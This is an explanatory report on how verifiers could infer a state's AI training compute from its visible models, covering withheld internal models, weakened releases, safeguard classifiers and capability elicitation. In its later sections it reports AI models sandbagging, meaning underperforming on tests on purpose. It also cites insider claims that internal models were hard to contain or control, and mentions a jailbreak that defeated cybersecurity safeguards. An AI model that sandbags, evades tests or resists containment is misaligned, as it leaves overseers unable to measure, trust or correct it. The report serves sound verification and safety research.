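# Withheld and Weakened AI Models: What a State's Visible AI Can Prove About Its Computing Power

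## How a state's AI models serve as evidence of its computing power

An artificial intelligence (AI) model gets its abilities from training, in which specialized chips adjust the numbers inside the model until it does its tasks well. This often takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training compute of that year's strongest models at about 10²⁵ FLOP.

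Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap this number. Any state that signed one would want to know whether the others were complying. It could ask to inspect their data centers, the buildings that house the chips. It could also test those states' visible AI models without anyone's permission and infer the compute behind them, but it would see only the models their owners chose to show.

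### Why an agreement would limit training compute

The case for a cap starts from the risks of the most capable models, usually called frontier models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) name two in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*: such models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and people could lose control of the models. A rule against dangerous development would address these risks directly, but nobody can yet write one that an inspector could apply. Scher and Thiergart (2024) concede in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that it is unclear how to tell dangerous future AI development from safe, so they use the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger.

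Compute is a convenient proxy because a model's loss, the standard measure of its prediction error, falls predictably as training compute rises. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) adds that regulators can count compute, detect it and deny people access to it, and that only a few companies make the chips. Algorithms and data, the other main inputs to AI progress, have no comparable physical form. Governments have already set thresholds in FLOP. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of how governments could regulate AI models after training, the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) set a reporting requirement at 10²⁶.

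### Undeclared training, and the difficulty of seeing it

The *verifier* is the state or international body that checks whether the parties keep an agreement. *Undeclared training* is training that a party does not report to the verifier. Baker and colleagues distinguish two places where it could happen. A state could train in a known data center and misreport what the chips are doing, for instance by describing a training run as inference (running a finished model). It could also train in a data center unknown to the verifier, or across many small clusters of chips scattered around the country.

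A state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals without making anyone much safer, so states may refuse limits that they cannot check. As of December 2026, the United States and China have announced no cap on training. They have agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

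A verifier with access to a data center could learn a good deal. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a power meter detected at least 96% of training runs that operators did not try to hide, but a verifier would need permission to install the meter. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) finds that states have no reliable way to get detailed knowledge of one another's computations from outside. Satellites and spies can give them a rough picture of a rival's investment in chips and power, but not much information about what the chips are computing.

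Hidden sites are even harder to account for. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a cluster of 5,000 Nvidia H100 data center chips draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. That is too little to stand out on a national grid, and a state could link many such clusters for one large training run.

A publicly available model is much easier to examine than the data center where it was trained, because the developer sells access and anyone with an account can question it. A model's capability depends partly on training compute, so its answers are some evidence of how much compute the developer used. The strength of that evidence depends on a chain of several inferences, any of which can be wrong.

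### The chain from a model's answers to a program's compute

The verifier starts with a model the state has shown and that model's test score. The verifier then estimates effective compute from the score, the training compute of one run from the effective compute, and the compute of the whole program from that run.

Owners decide which of their models enter the chain. *Shown capability* is the best performance outsiders have seen from any model of a given state or developer. *True capability* is the best performance of any model the state or developer has, seen or unseen. A *withheld model* is a trained model that outsiders cannot use or test, whether or not they know it exists. *Selective release* means choosing which models, or which versions of a model, outsiders get to see. A *weakened release* is a released version that performs below what its owner could have released. The *withholding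 gap* is the difference between true and shown capability. One can measure it in time (how many months behind the public model is), in test score or in compute.

A test score records what a model did on one occasion, with one set of instructions and tools. *Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. This can take a lot of work, such as trying different prompts, giving the model software tools, or training it a little further on the task. Scher and Thiergart list several ways elicitation can fail. Evaluators may lack the resources or the access, or the best technique may still be undiscovered. The developer may make the model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. Each of these failures leaves the score below what the model can do.

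To get from a score to compute, the verifier needs some account of how the two are related. *Algorithmic efficiency* is how much capability a developer gets from each unit of training compute. Better training methods raise it, and so, in the simple notation used here, does better data. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With K for capability, A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute, the relation is

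K = f(A × C)

where f is an increasing function, so that more effective compute always means more capability. Each model has its own K. A state's true K is the largest among all its models, while its shown K is the largest that outsiders have observed, and so shown K is at most equal to true K. A verifier that has only public models to test can put nothing but shown K into the formula.

Because f is increasing, one can run it backward:

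A × C = f⁻¹(K)

This step assumes that the verifier knows f, which it would have to estimate from models whose compute and scores are both known. There are not many such models because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out, companies do not always disclose the compute they used or even keep exact track of it. A deeper problem is that the predictable quantity is loss, which is only indirectly related to whether a model can, for example, find a flaw in software. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, judges that the field has no strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development will affect the resulting capabilities.

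Suppose the verifier gets past that and has a fair estimate of effective compute. It still has to divide by A:

C = f⁻¹(K) / A

Identical test scores can come from a training run that broke a compute cap or from one that complied with it, depending on the value of A. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP, and a state releases a model whose scores would have taken 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach with the methods of an earlier baseline year, for which A equals 1. If the state's developers have methods twice as efficient as the baseline, the run took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and broke the cap. If their methods are ten times as efficient, the run took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stayed well under the cap.

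A model's answers don't directly reveal A, which keeps rising. Baker and colleagues note that a given AI capability needs less compute over time. Harack and colleagues design their verification schemes on the pessimistic assumption that algorithmic progress may drastically increase what a fixed amount of compute can do.

Developers can also draw on capability that some earlier training run has already paid for. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger one and keeps much of its performance, so that the small model's own training compute says little about how the capability came into being. Pistillo and Villalobos, whose work *Beyond Training* summarizes, identify four ways to reach frontier capability while staying under a training threshold:

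- fine-tuning (further training) of a smaller model that someone has already trained
- reusing components of existing models
- expanding an existing model into a larger one
- spending extra compute when the model answers, beyond the level that would normally be efficient

To a verifier who counts only the final run, all four look like a high A.

The last step is to infer a program's total compute from one training run. *Program compute* is all the compute a program uses, including experiments, failed runs, data generation and running its models. It is always larger than the training compute of any single model, but the ratio between the two is not fixed. Even a single run's compute can be counted in more than one way. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated some calculations to save memory.

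The amount of compute used for research varies far more. Scher cites Peter Barnett, another researcher on AI agreements, who found that around half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 took less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small. Yet practitioners report that many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones fail takes substantial compute. Two programs could therefore end up with similar models after using very different amounts of compute, depending on how well their researchers guessed which ideas would work at scale.

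A state under suspicion could exploit the same looseness. If a verifier showed that a developer had used far more compute than its visible models seemed to need, the developer could reply that it had spread the compute over several models or wasted much of it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* anticipates this excuse, and an outsider would find either claim hard to refute.

### Who has proposed this kind of evidence

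Capability testing gets little attention in the literature on verification. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers, including satellite imagery, energy monitoring and customs records. They do not include testing a state's models, though they did not intend the list to be complete.

Scher and Thiergart do include it, but in a slightly different role from the one described above. They consider a state that agrees to have a model evaluated and then hands over the wrong one. To guard against this, they suggest that other countries could use their intelligence services to find out whether the state is running far more capable models elsewhere. Their proposal therefore compares one model's capability with that of others. Inferring compute takes the extra steps through f and A, and for these Scher and Thiergart only point to possible research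 on inferring a model's general capabilities, or other hidden properties, from what outsiders can observe.

Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring both the models deployed in the outside world and those that a developer uses only internally and keeps secret. A verifier could monitor deployed models by interacting with them, or by looking at their economic impact and at how much work a country has automated. Scher and Thiergart think this may be relatively easy, and estimate that it would take one to three years to develop. Monitoring secret models is harder and would require cyber espionage or human sources, such as spies, whistleblowers and officials who accidentally reveal information. Two of the most important uses of advanced AI, developing further AI and cyber operations, may be difficult to detect at all.

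Scher and Thiergart's expectations about how states will deploy AI are in some tension. They write that states might deploy powerful systems widely because the economic benefits would be massive. Elsewhere in the same report, they expect that under international verification, frontier models will run mostly inside the organizations that built them, while publicly available capabilities lag behind. Both could be true of the same state at different times, or of different models. A state could also deploy a model across its ministries and factories without giving any foreigner an account, in which case outsiders might see the model's effects but not its answers. But if frontier models do mostly stay inside those organizations, the easier half of the proposal measures the wrong models, and a verifier has to rely on the harder half.

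Scher returned to the subject in June 2026 with a catalog of 28 mechanisms for checking a ban on frontier AI research. One is to have third parties evaluate AI models for unexplained capability gains. The agreement he has in mind restricts both compute and research to stop AI capabilities from improving. If they improve anyway, someone has made progress on compute, research, or both. Scher thinks this mechanism could be useful where a verifier has little visibility into AI development, for instance because governments lack the political will to allow more.

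Scher ranks this method eleventh in priority among his twelve mechanisms for declared organizations, which are the AI developers and others that have identified themselves to the verifier. The verifier needs access to every model it evaluates, so the method cannot work when development is entirely secret. It could work on unreleased models if the verifier were allowed to test them. Models are also getting better at recognizing tests, and current evaluation techniques do not handle this well. Scher concludes that a measured gain gives the verifier a reason to investigate but can never be definitive evidence.

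Scher's version avoids one difficulty that a plain compute cap would face. A rise in K means that A × C has gone up for some model, but the test cannot show which factor rose. This may not matter much under an agreement that restricts both algorithmic research and compute, because an unexplained rise in either is suspicious. Under an agreement that caps only training compute, a state can attribute every unexplained gain to algorithmic progress, and it may be right.

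### Strong models and weak models

A verifier might hope to use a state's visible AI models to establish the least computing power the state could have (a *lower bound*) and the most it could have (an *upper bound*). A lower bound above the cap would prove a breach, and an upper bound below the cap would prove compliance.

Whether a strong model that a state shows proves that the state used much compute depends on A and on whether the capability came from the state's own training or from somebody else's model. Testers have seen what the model can do, and the existence of a better, hidden model would not reduce the compute needed to train this one.

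A verifier can infer from a weak shown model that a state used little compute only by assuming that shown K is close to true K, and a state that has broken the agreement has every reason to make that assumption false. Even if the verifier knew f and A perfectly, the calculation would give the exact training compute of the shown model rather than the one in question.

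## Models that developers keep to themselves

A verifier who tests the shown model makes a larger error when the hidden model is much stronger. For a long time, outsiders had little more than anecdotes about the size of this difference. In late 2026, two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each published a chart of their models' progress that includes models the public cannot use. These charts allow a first estimate of the withholding gap.

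### Four kinds of withheld model

Developers withhold some models only until release. Acharya and Delaney's *The Hidden AI Frontier* gives the example of OpenAI, which had another, unreleased model when it launched GPT-5 in early August 2025. That model had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, but the public would not get it for months. A verifier who hears of such a model before its release knows that it exists and what results the developer has announced. After the release, the verifier can test the model and work out how long the developer withheld it. This requires the date training ended, which usually only the developer can supply. The released version may also differ from the one the developer withheld.

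Other models go only to chosen partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. A foreign verifier would probably not get into that program, but it could measure most of Mythos's capabilities by testing Fable, though not those the safeguards block. It would have to rely on Anthropic's statement that both products use the same model. If a developer gave its partners a separate and stronger model, the verifier would depend on what the partners published or accidentally revealed.

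A developer may also use a model internally and admit that it does. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. The researchers expected a growing number of the most advanced systems to stay internal, possibly for as long as they were in use, because a company that automates its own AI research can pull further ahead of its rivals. In this case, the verifier knows that the model exists and may have some figures from the developer, but cannot check them.

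The remaining possibility is a model that outsiders do not know about. The verifier then has no model to test and no claim to question, and the public evidence may look the same as if the model did not exist.

A model can pass through several of these stages. It may start out unknown, then appear as an unnamed point on a company's chart, go to a few partners and finally reach the public. A verifier who classifies a model should therefore date the classification. The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published all concern models the companies had acknowledged, so they provide no direct evidence about unknown ones.

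### What pretraining loss measures

Both companies reported pretraining loss, which measures a language model after only the first of its two main training stages. In that stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In the second, reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code or solving science problems and receives rewards for doing them well.

To compute it, the developer takes a text that the model has not seen and splits it into tokens, which are short pieces of text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is

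L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p(tᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next at position i. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power L, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, which means that the model is on average about as unsure as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

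In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed that developers compare their models by this measure and use it in shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own values as a first step. Twelve days later, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, releasing the same kind of curve for the Claude models and giving reasons not to rely on loss alone.

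Anthropic's best public model has a loss of 0.237 and OpenAI's has 0.761, but these values can't be compared directly. OpenAI measured its models on material from its own codebase, and some texts are more predictable than others. The loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a whole passage, so that the sum in the formula is −90 for both. If one developer splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their models have losses of 0.90 and 0.75, though neither model is the better predictor. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that each company uses its own data and units, and that only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

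This makes it harder for a verifier to rank two states' developers. It matters less for estimating the withholding gap, which compares a company's internal model with its own public one.

### How far the internal models are ahead

Anthropic's chart ends with three internal models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, gives their values on the chart and their scores on AECI. AECI is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Unlike loss, AECI measures finished models, including what they learned in reinforcement learning.

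| Month in 2026 | Public Claude model released that month | Its loss | Its AECI | Internal model's loss | Internal model's AECI | AECI gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 | 0.238 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 | 0.231 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 | 0.225 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The November gap of 6.9 points is slightly larger than the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, which scored 142.5 and 149 on the same index. It is also larger than the 4.7-point improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

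The AECI gap grew with each row, while the gap in loss stayed between 0.010 and 0.012. One explanation is that Anthropic got more out of reinforcement learning in its later internal models. But there are only three pairs, and the size of each gap depends partly on how recently Anthropic had released a model.

The most direct way to measure the gap in months is to see how long a public model takes to catch up. The August internal model had an AECI of 175.8, which Opus 5.5 passed in September. Measured by loss, no public Claude model reached the August model's level until Fable 5.2 in November. The September internal model had an AECI of 181.8, and no public Claude model had matched it when Kaplan's article appeared on December 4, at least two months later.

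For the November model one has to divide the gap by a rate of progress, and the answer depends on the rate:

- At 29 AECI points a year, the trend that dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses in discussing an earlier chart of Anthropic's models, 6.9 points is a little under three months.
- Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, and at that pace the gap is about three and a half months.
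- The internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November, which makes it two months.
- The public models' loss fell by 0.013 between June and November, and at that pace the gap of 0.012 in loss is four to five months.

Two to five months is therefore a fair summary for Anthropic, though in one respect it is probably a minimum. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan identifies the lowest-loss model on the chart as the strongest that Anthropic currently uses internally. Any stronger model that Anthropic has trained but not yet used would also count toward its true capability.

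OpenAI's chart includes one unreleased model, from November. Its loss is 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model. This gap of 0.029 is about the same as the gap between GPT-4o and the later GPT-4.5. Kaplan had no capability score for the unreleased model, so nobody outside OpenAI can convert the gap to index points. Converting it to months requires knowing how fast OpenAI's loss has been falling, and that rate changed abruptly in 2026.

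### The acceleration of 2026

METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, analyzed OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to the loss values for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, leaving out the unreleased one. From 2022 to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. It then fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The unreleased model is a little over two months ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at the newer rate, but would be sixteen months ahead at the older one.

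The newer rate makes sense for November 2026 because both models belong to the fast period. Whether it will still apply a year later depends on what caused the break. Another LessWrong post, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), argues that OpenAI was catching up, having failed for two years to scale up pretraining before it solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI's own numbers fit this account fairly well. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) observes that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at pretraining than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. If gw is right, the rapid fall is a one-time gain, and the same difference in loss could represent many more months of work in 2027 than in 2026.

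There is also some doubt about the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artifact. thezvi thinks this unlikely but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text to test on, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The small test set matters both for the older part of the curve and for comparing two models from the same month, while the change in tokenization matters more for the older part.

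A bigger problem for a verifier is that loss does not always track capability. The capability indices show no acceleration as large as the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, summarizes a possible explanation that METR offered in December. Models may differ in how well they use additional text they write while working on a problem, so two models with the same loss could perform quite differently when allowed to write more. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

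In Kaplan's examples, GPT-4o and o1 both have a pretraining loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, yet their AECI scores are 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scores only 137. Much of this discrepancy comes from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. OpenAI's internal model could therefore be further ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra than the 0.029 difference in loss suggests if it has already had extensive reinforcement learning, or less far ahead in practice if that training is unfinished.

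A verifier also cannot tell from a loss value which abilities a hidden model has. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes Pachocki as saying that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. These are useful reference points in hindsight, but the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment that thezvi quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which values.

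The gap in compute is even harder to estimate. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, but an upper limit for most of the public models does not show how much more compute, if any, went into the internal ones.

### What insiders report

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article on the news site Axios published at about the same time as the companies' charts, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe they can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some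 wanted to stop training new ones.

"Far more powerful" can be consistent with a lead of two to five months. Progress was fast enough in 2026 that a few months made a large difference, as the comparison with o1 and o3 suggests. Mills's sources also had particular abilities in mind. Unreleased models had already produced major results in mathematics, and an index that averages over many tests can understate a large gain in one field. But the sources were anonymous and gave no scores, and people who are frightened by a model, or who want their employer to slow down, may describe it in stronger terms than a test result would support. The charts are better evidence of the size of the gap.

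Mills's report adds that public models might stop catching up with internal ones, which the charts cannot show. The estimates in months assume that the public eventually gets a model as good as today's internal one. If developers decide their strongest models are too dangerous to release, public models could stay where they are while internal ones improve. Neither company told Mills that it had adopted such a policy. OpenAI said it had new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

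Outside evaluators have had some access to the internal models, and their experience suggests what developers will let others report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Although Anthropic had invited METR in and cooperated with it, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers.

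### From companies to states

A state's withholding gap is the difference between the best model that any of its companies has and the best that any of them has shown, not the average of the companies' gaps. Suppose one company shows a model that scores 170 and withholds one that scores 178, while a second shows 180 and withholds 182. The first company's gap is 8 points, but the state's is only 2, because the model the second company has shown outscores everything the first has.

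Competition therefore tends to narrow the gap between the capability a state has and the capability it shows. A company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival that releases, and the rival's release raises the state's shown capability. This effect depends on companies deciding independently, and a government that could stop all of them from releasing would remove it. Government laboratories do not need customers, so they lack this incentive to release. Stix and colleagues also mention that companies might merge with government projects or come under partial state control.

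The US government showed in 2026 that it could keep a commercial model off the market. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month had called only for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

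The withdrawal did not reduce the shown capability of the United States, because outsiders had already seen what Anthropic's models could do and those results still counted. But outsiders could not run new tests for nearly three weeks. If the department had acted before the release, foreign verifiers would have had no results, and the country's AI would have looked weaker than it was, even though its computing power had not changed.

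There is much less public evidence about China. The loss curves cover only American companies' models, and no public measurement of comparable quality shows how far Chinese developers' internal models are ahead of their released ones. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run the models and test them thoroughly. This is more openness than OpenAI or Anthropic offers for its best models, but a company can publish one model and keep a better one private.

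China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, regulate services offered to the public in mainland China, which gives the authorities a say in what reaches Chinese users. The measures exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so these rules allow a developer to keep a model internal. There is no solid public evidence on whether officials have told any developer to withhold its strongest model. If the best public Chinese model is some months behind the best public American one, a verifier cannot tell from test scores how much of the gap comes from less compute and how much from selective release.

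The two to five months measured at Anthropic, even with a margin added, can't safely be applied to every state. OpenAI and Anthropic published their figures to support proposals for pacing AI development, and Pachocki acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A state breaking an agreement would want to hide where it stands. It could also falsify the number easily. Kaplan points out, in 机器之心's account, that a developer can make pretraining loss look worse without hurting the finished model, for example by changing how it adjusts the learning rate late in training. The developer loses almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss.

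The companies' gaps are also small because they sell access to their models, so their public models keep following the internal ones. A state might not do this. If it stopped releasing models while its hidden program kept gaining 29 AECI points a year, the trend from dprkay's post, the gap would be 29 points after one year and 58 after two. The one-year gap alone would be more than four times Anthropic's in November 2026. Without revenue or feedback from users, a secret program might well advance more slowly, but its gap would grow as long as it made any progress.

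A complete halt in releases would attract attention, but a state could avoid this by releasing every model eighteen months late. If progress were steady, its public models would improve as fast as its hidden ones, and a verifier plotting the public scores would see no break in the curve. The hidden models would stay about 43 points ahead.

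## Released models that are weaker than they could be

An owner can widen the withholding gap by releasing models late, without making them worse, or by releasing weakened models. Outsiders can test a weakened model, but its score understates what the owner has, so a compute estimate based on that score can be too low.

A tester may be able to recover the missing performance through elicitation if the released model has it but something blocks it, such as a filter on certain topics or a limit on computing time. Elicitation cannot recover performance that exists only in another model.

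### Why developers release weaker models

Developers often release weaker models to reduce costs. A small model runs faster and on fewer chips than a large one, so developers distill large models into small ones. The research group Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than BERT, the model it was distilled from. Training DistilBERT took 3% of the compute used to train BERT, yet it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities.

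In April 2025, Meta released two models from its Llama 4 family and announced a larger one, Behemoth, without releasing it. Epoch AI reports that Meta trained the two smaller models by distilling them from Behemoth. Anyone could download the released models and test them thoroughly, but outsiders knew about Behemoth only because Meta had announced it.

Developers also save money by limiting how much computing a model does for each answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and usually do better on hard problems when they can write more. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 at its high setting scored 77%. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the scores were 50% and 95%. The comparison does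 not show how much of the gain came from the extra training and how much from the longer reasoning.

More computing does not always help, so a tester has to try several settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 notes in a correction that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at "high" effort, not at the maximum. In that test, a model runs a simulated business.

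Some models lack particular skills because their developers avoided teaching them. Mowshowitz's post *Claude Opus 5*, on the thezvi blog, describes a model that Anthropic offers as a match for Fable 5 on many practical tasks at half the price. It is weaker at cyberattacks and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic left out the relevant training. A tester who finds Opus 5 weak at cyberattacks is right about that model but would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic has no model that is good at them.

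A model may also do worse on a test than it would elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal, in which a model declines a request for safety reasons. A refusal is usually easy to see, while a sandbagging model may give a wrong answer that looks like its best effort. The developer may have built in the underperformance, or it may come from goals the model picked up in training.

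Sandbagging can also be accidental. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that a developer who tries to remove a dangerous skill may only suppress it. Training a model to refuse less often may likewise teach it to underperform quietly. Finding sandbagging therefore does not prove that the developer meant to deceive anyone, and the other forms of weakness are even weaker evidence of such intent.

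### Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of access

Safety is the other common reason for releasing a weakened model. For example, Anthropic builds two products, Fable and Mythos, on one underlying model. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the November 2026 versions differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos.

Anthropic's documents on earlier versions explain how this works. Fable 5 came with classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of request. They covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, and attempts to distill the model or use it to develop frontier AI. When a classifier triggered in one of Anthropic's apps, an Opus model (at first Claude Opus 4.8) answered instead of Fable, and the user got a notice. Programmers who connected their own software to Fable got a refusal with a reason, unless they had asked for the substitution.

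Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 when the classifiers did not trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 when they did. Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 4.8 at developing cyberattacks. A member of the public who tested Fable 5 on cyberattack development was therefore mostly measuring Opus 4.8.

The safeguards lower other scores too. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a programming blog post, cites Anthropic's figures for the next versions. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because the cybersecurity classifiers triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models acknowledges that the classifiers will block some harmless requests because the company wanted a wide safety margin.

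A developer can also change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August 7 update that cut biology-related substitutions by about 85%. A verifier who tested Fable 5 on biology before and after that date could have recorded a capability gain that required no training. Scher's proposed check for unexplained capability gains might raise a false alarm in such a case.

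Outsiders can sometimes jailbreak a model by wording or arranging requests so that its safeguards fail. In early June, Anthropic judged that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult, though not impossible. Within days, a jailbreak prompted the US export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. A verifier can hardly rely on a jailbreak if the developer can block it in three weeks.

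Many users thought that Fable 5 had become less capable when it returned. According to paddo, an outside testing firm showed within a day that the model was the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. But Anthropic had published a description of its classifiers. If a state secretly substituted a weaker model, testers would find it harder to work out why the scores had dropped.

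### What each kind of access recovers

With public access, a tester can send requests and read the answers. With fine-tuning access, the tester can also train the model a little further, usually through the developer's service. A tester who has the weights can run the model on other chips, without the developer's filters, and can examine or alter what happens inside it.

| Form of weakness | Public access | Fine-tuning access | Weights |
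|---|---|---|---|
| Small model distilled from a larger one | The small model's own performance | Somewhat more, some of it newly taught | All of the small model's performance, but not the larger model's |
| Strong model behind safeguards | Performance on topics the safeguards allow, plus whatever a jailbreak reveals | Little more while the developer's filters stay in place | Nearly everything |
| Limited computing time per answer | Part of the loss, through repeated attempts and better tools | Part of the loss, under the same time limit | As much as the tester's own chips allow |
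| Missing skills | Nothing, because the weakness is real | Nothing, unless the developer only suppressed the skill | Nothing, with the same exception |
| Sandbagging | Little if the sandbagging is skillful | Possibly all of it, if the tester trains on the right task | The same, plus what work on the model's internals adds |

Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills as well as reveal skills it already has. If a model improves after thousands of examples, it may have learned the skill from them, in which case the tester is partly responsible for the higher score. A model that improves sharply after one example almost certainly had most of the skill already. A tester who wants to know what the developer achieved should therefore use as few examples as possible.

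Even full access to a model can leave some of its performance unmeasured. Anthropic tests dangerous capabilities partly on "helpful-only" versions of its models, with the safeguards removed. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 still sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thinks this did not significantly affect its conclusions. An outside tester working from the weights would first have to make a helpful-only version.

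### Experiments on recovering hidden performance

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can adjust their performance to roughly the level of a weaker system. To measure how much hidden performance testers can recover, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. Greenblatt and colleagues worked with such models the same year. Their password-locked models do badly on a task unless the request contains a particular piece of text, the password. Researchers who have the password can measure a model's full ability, then see how much of it testers recover without the password.

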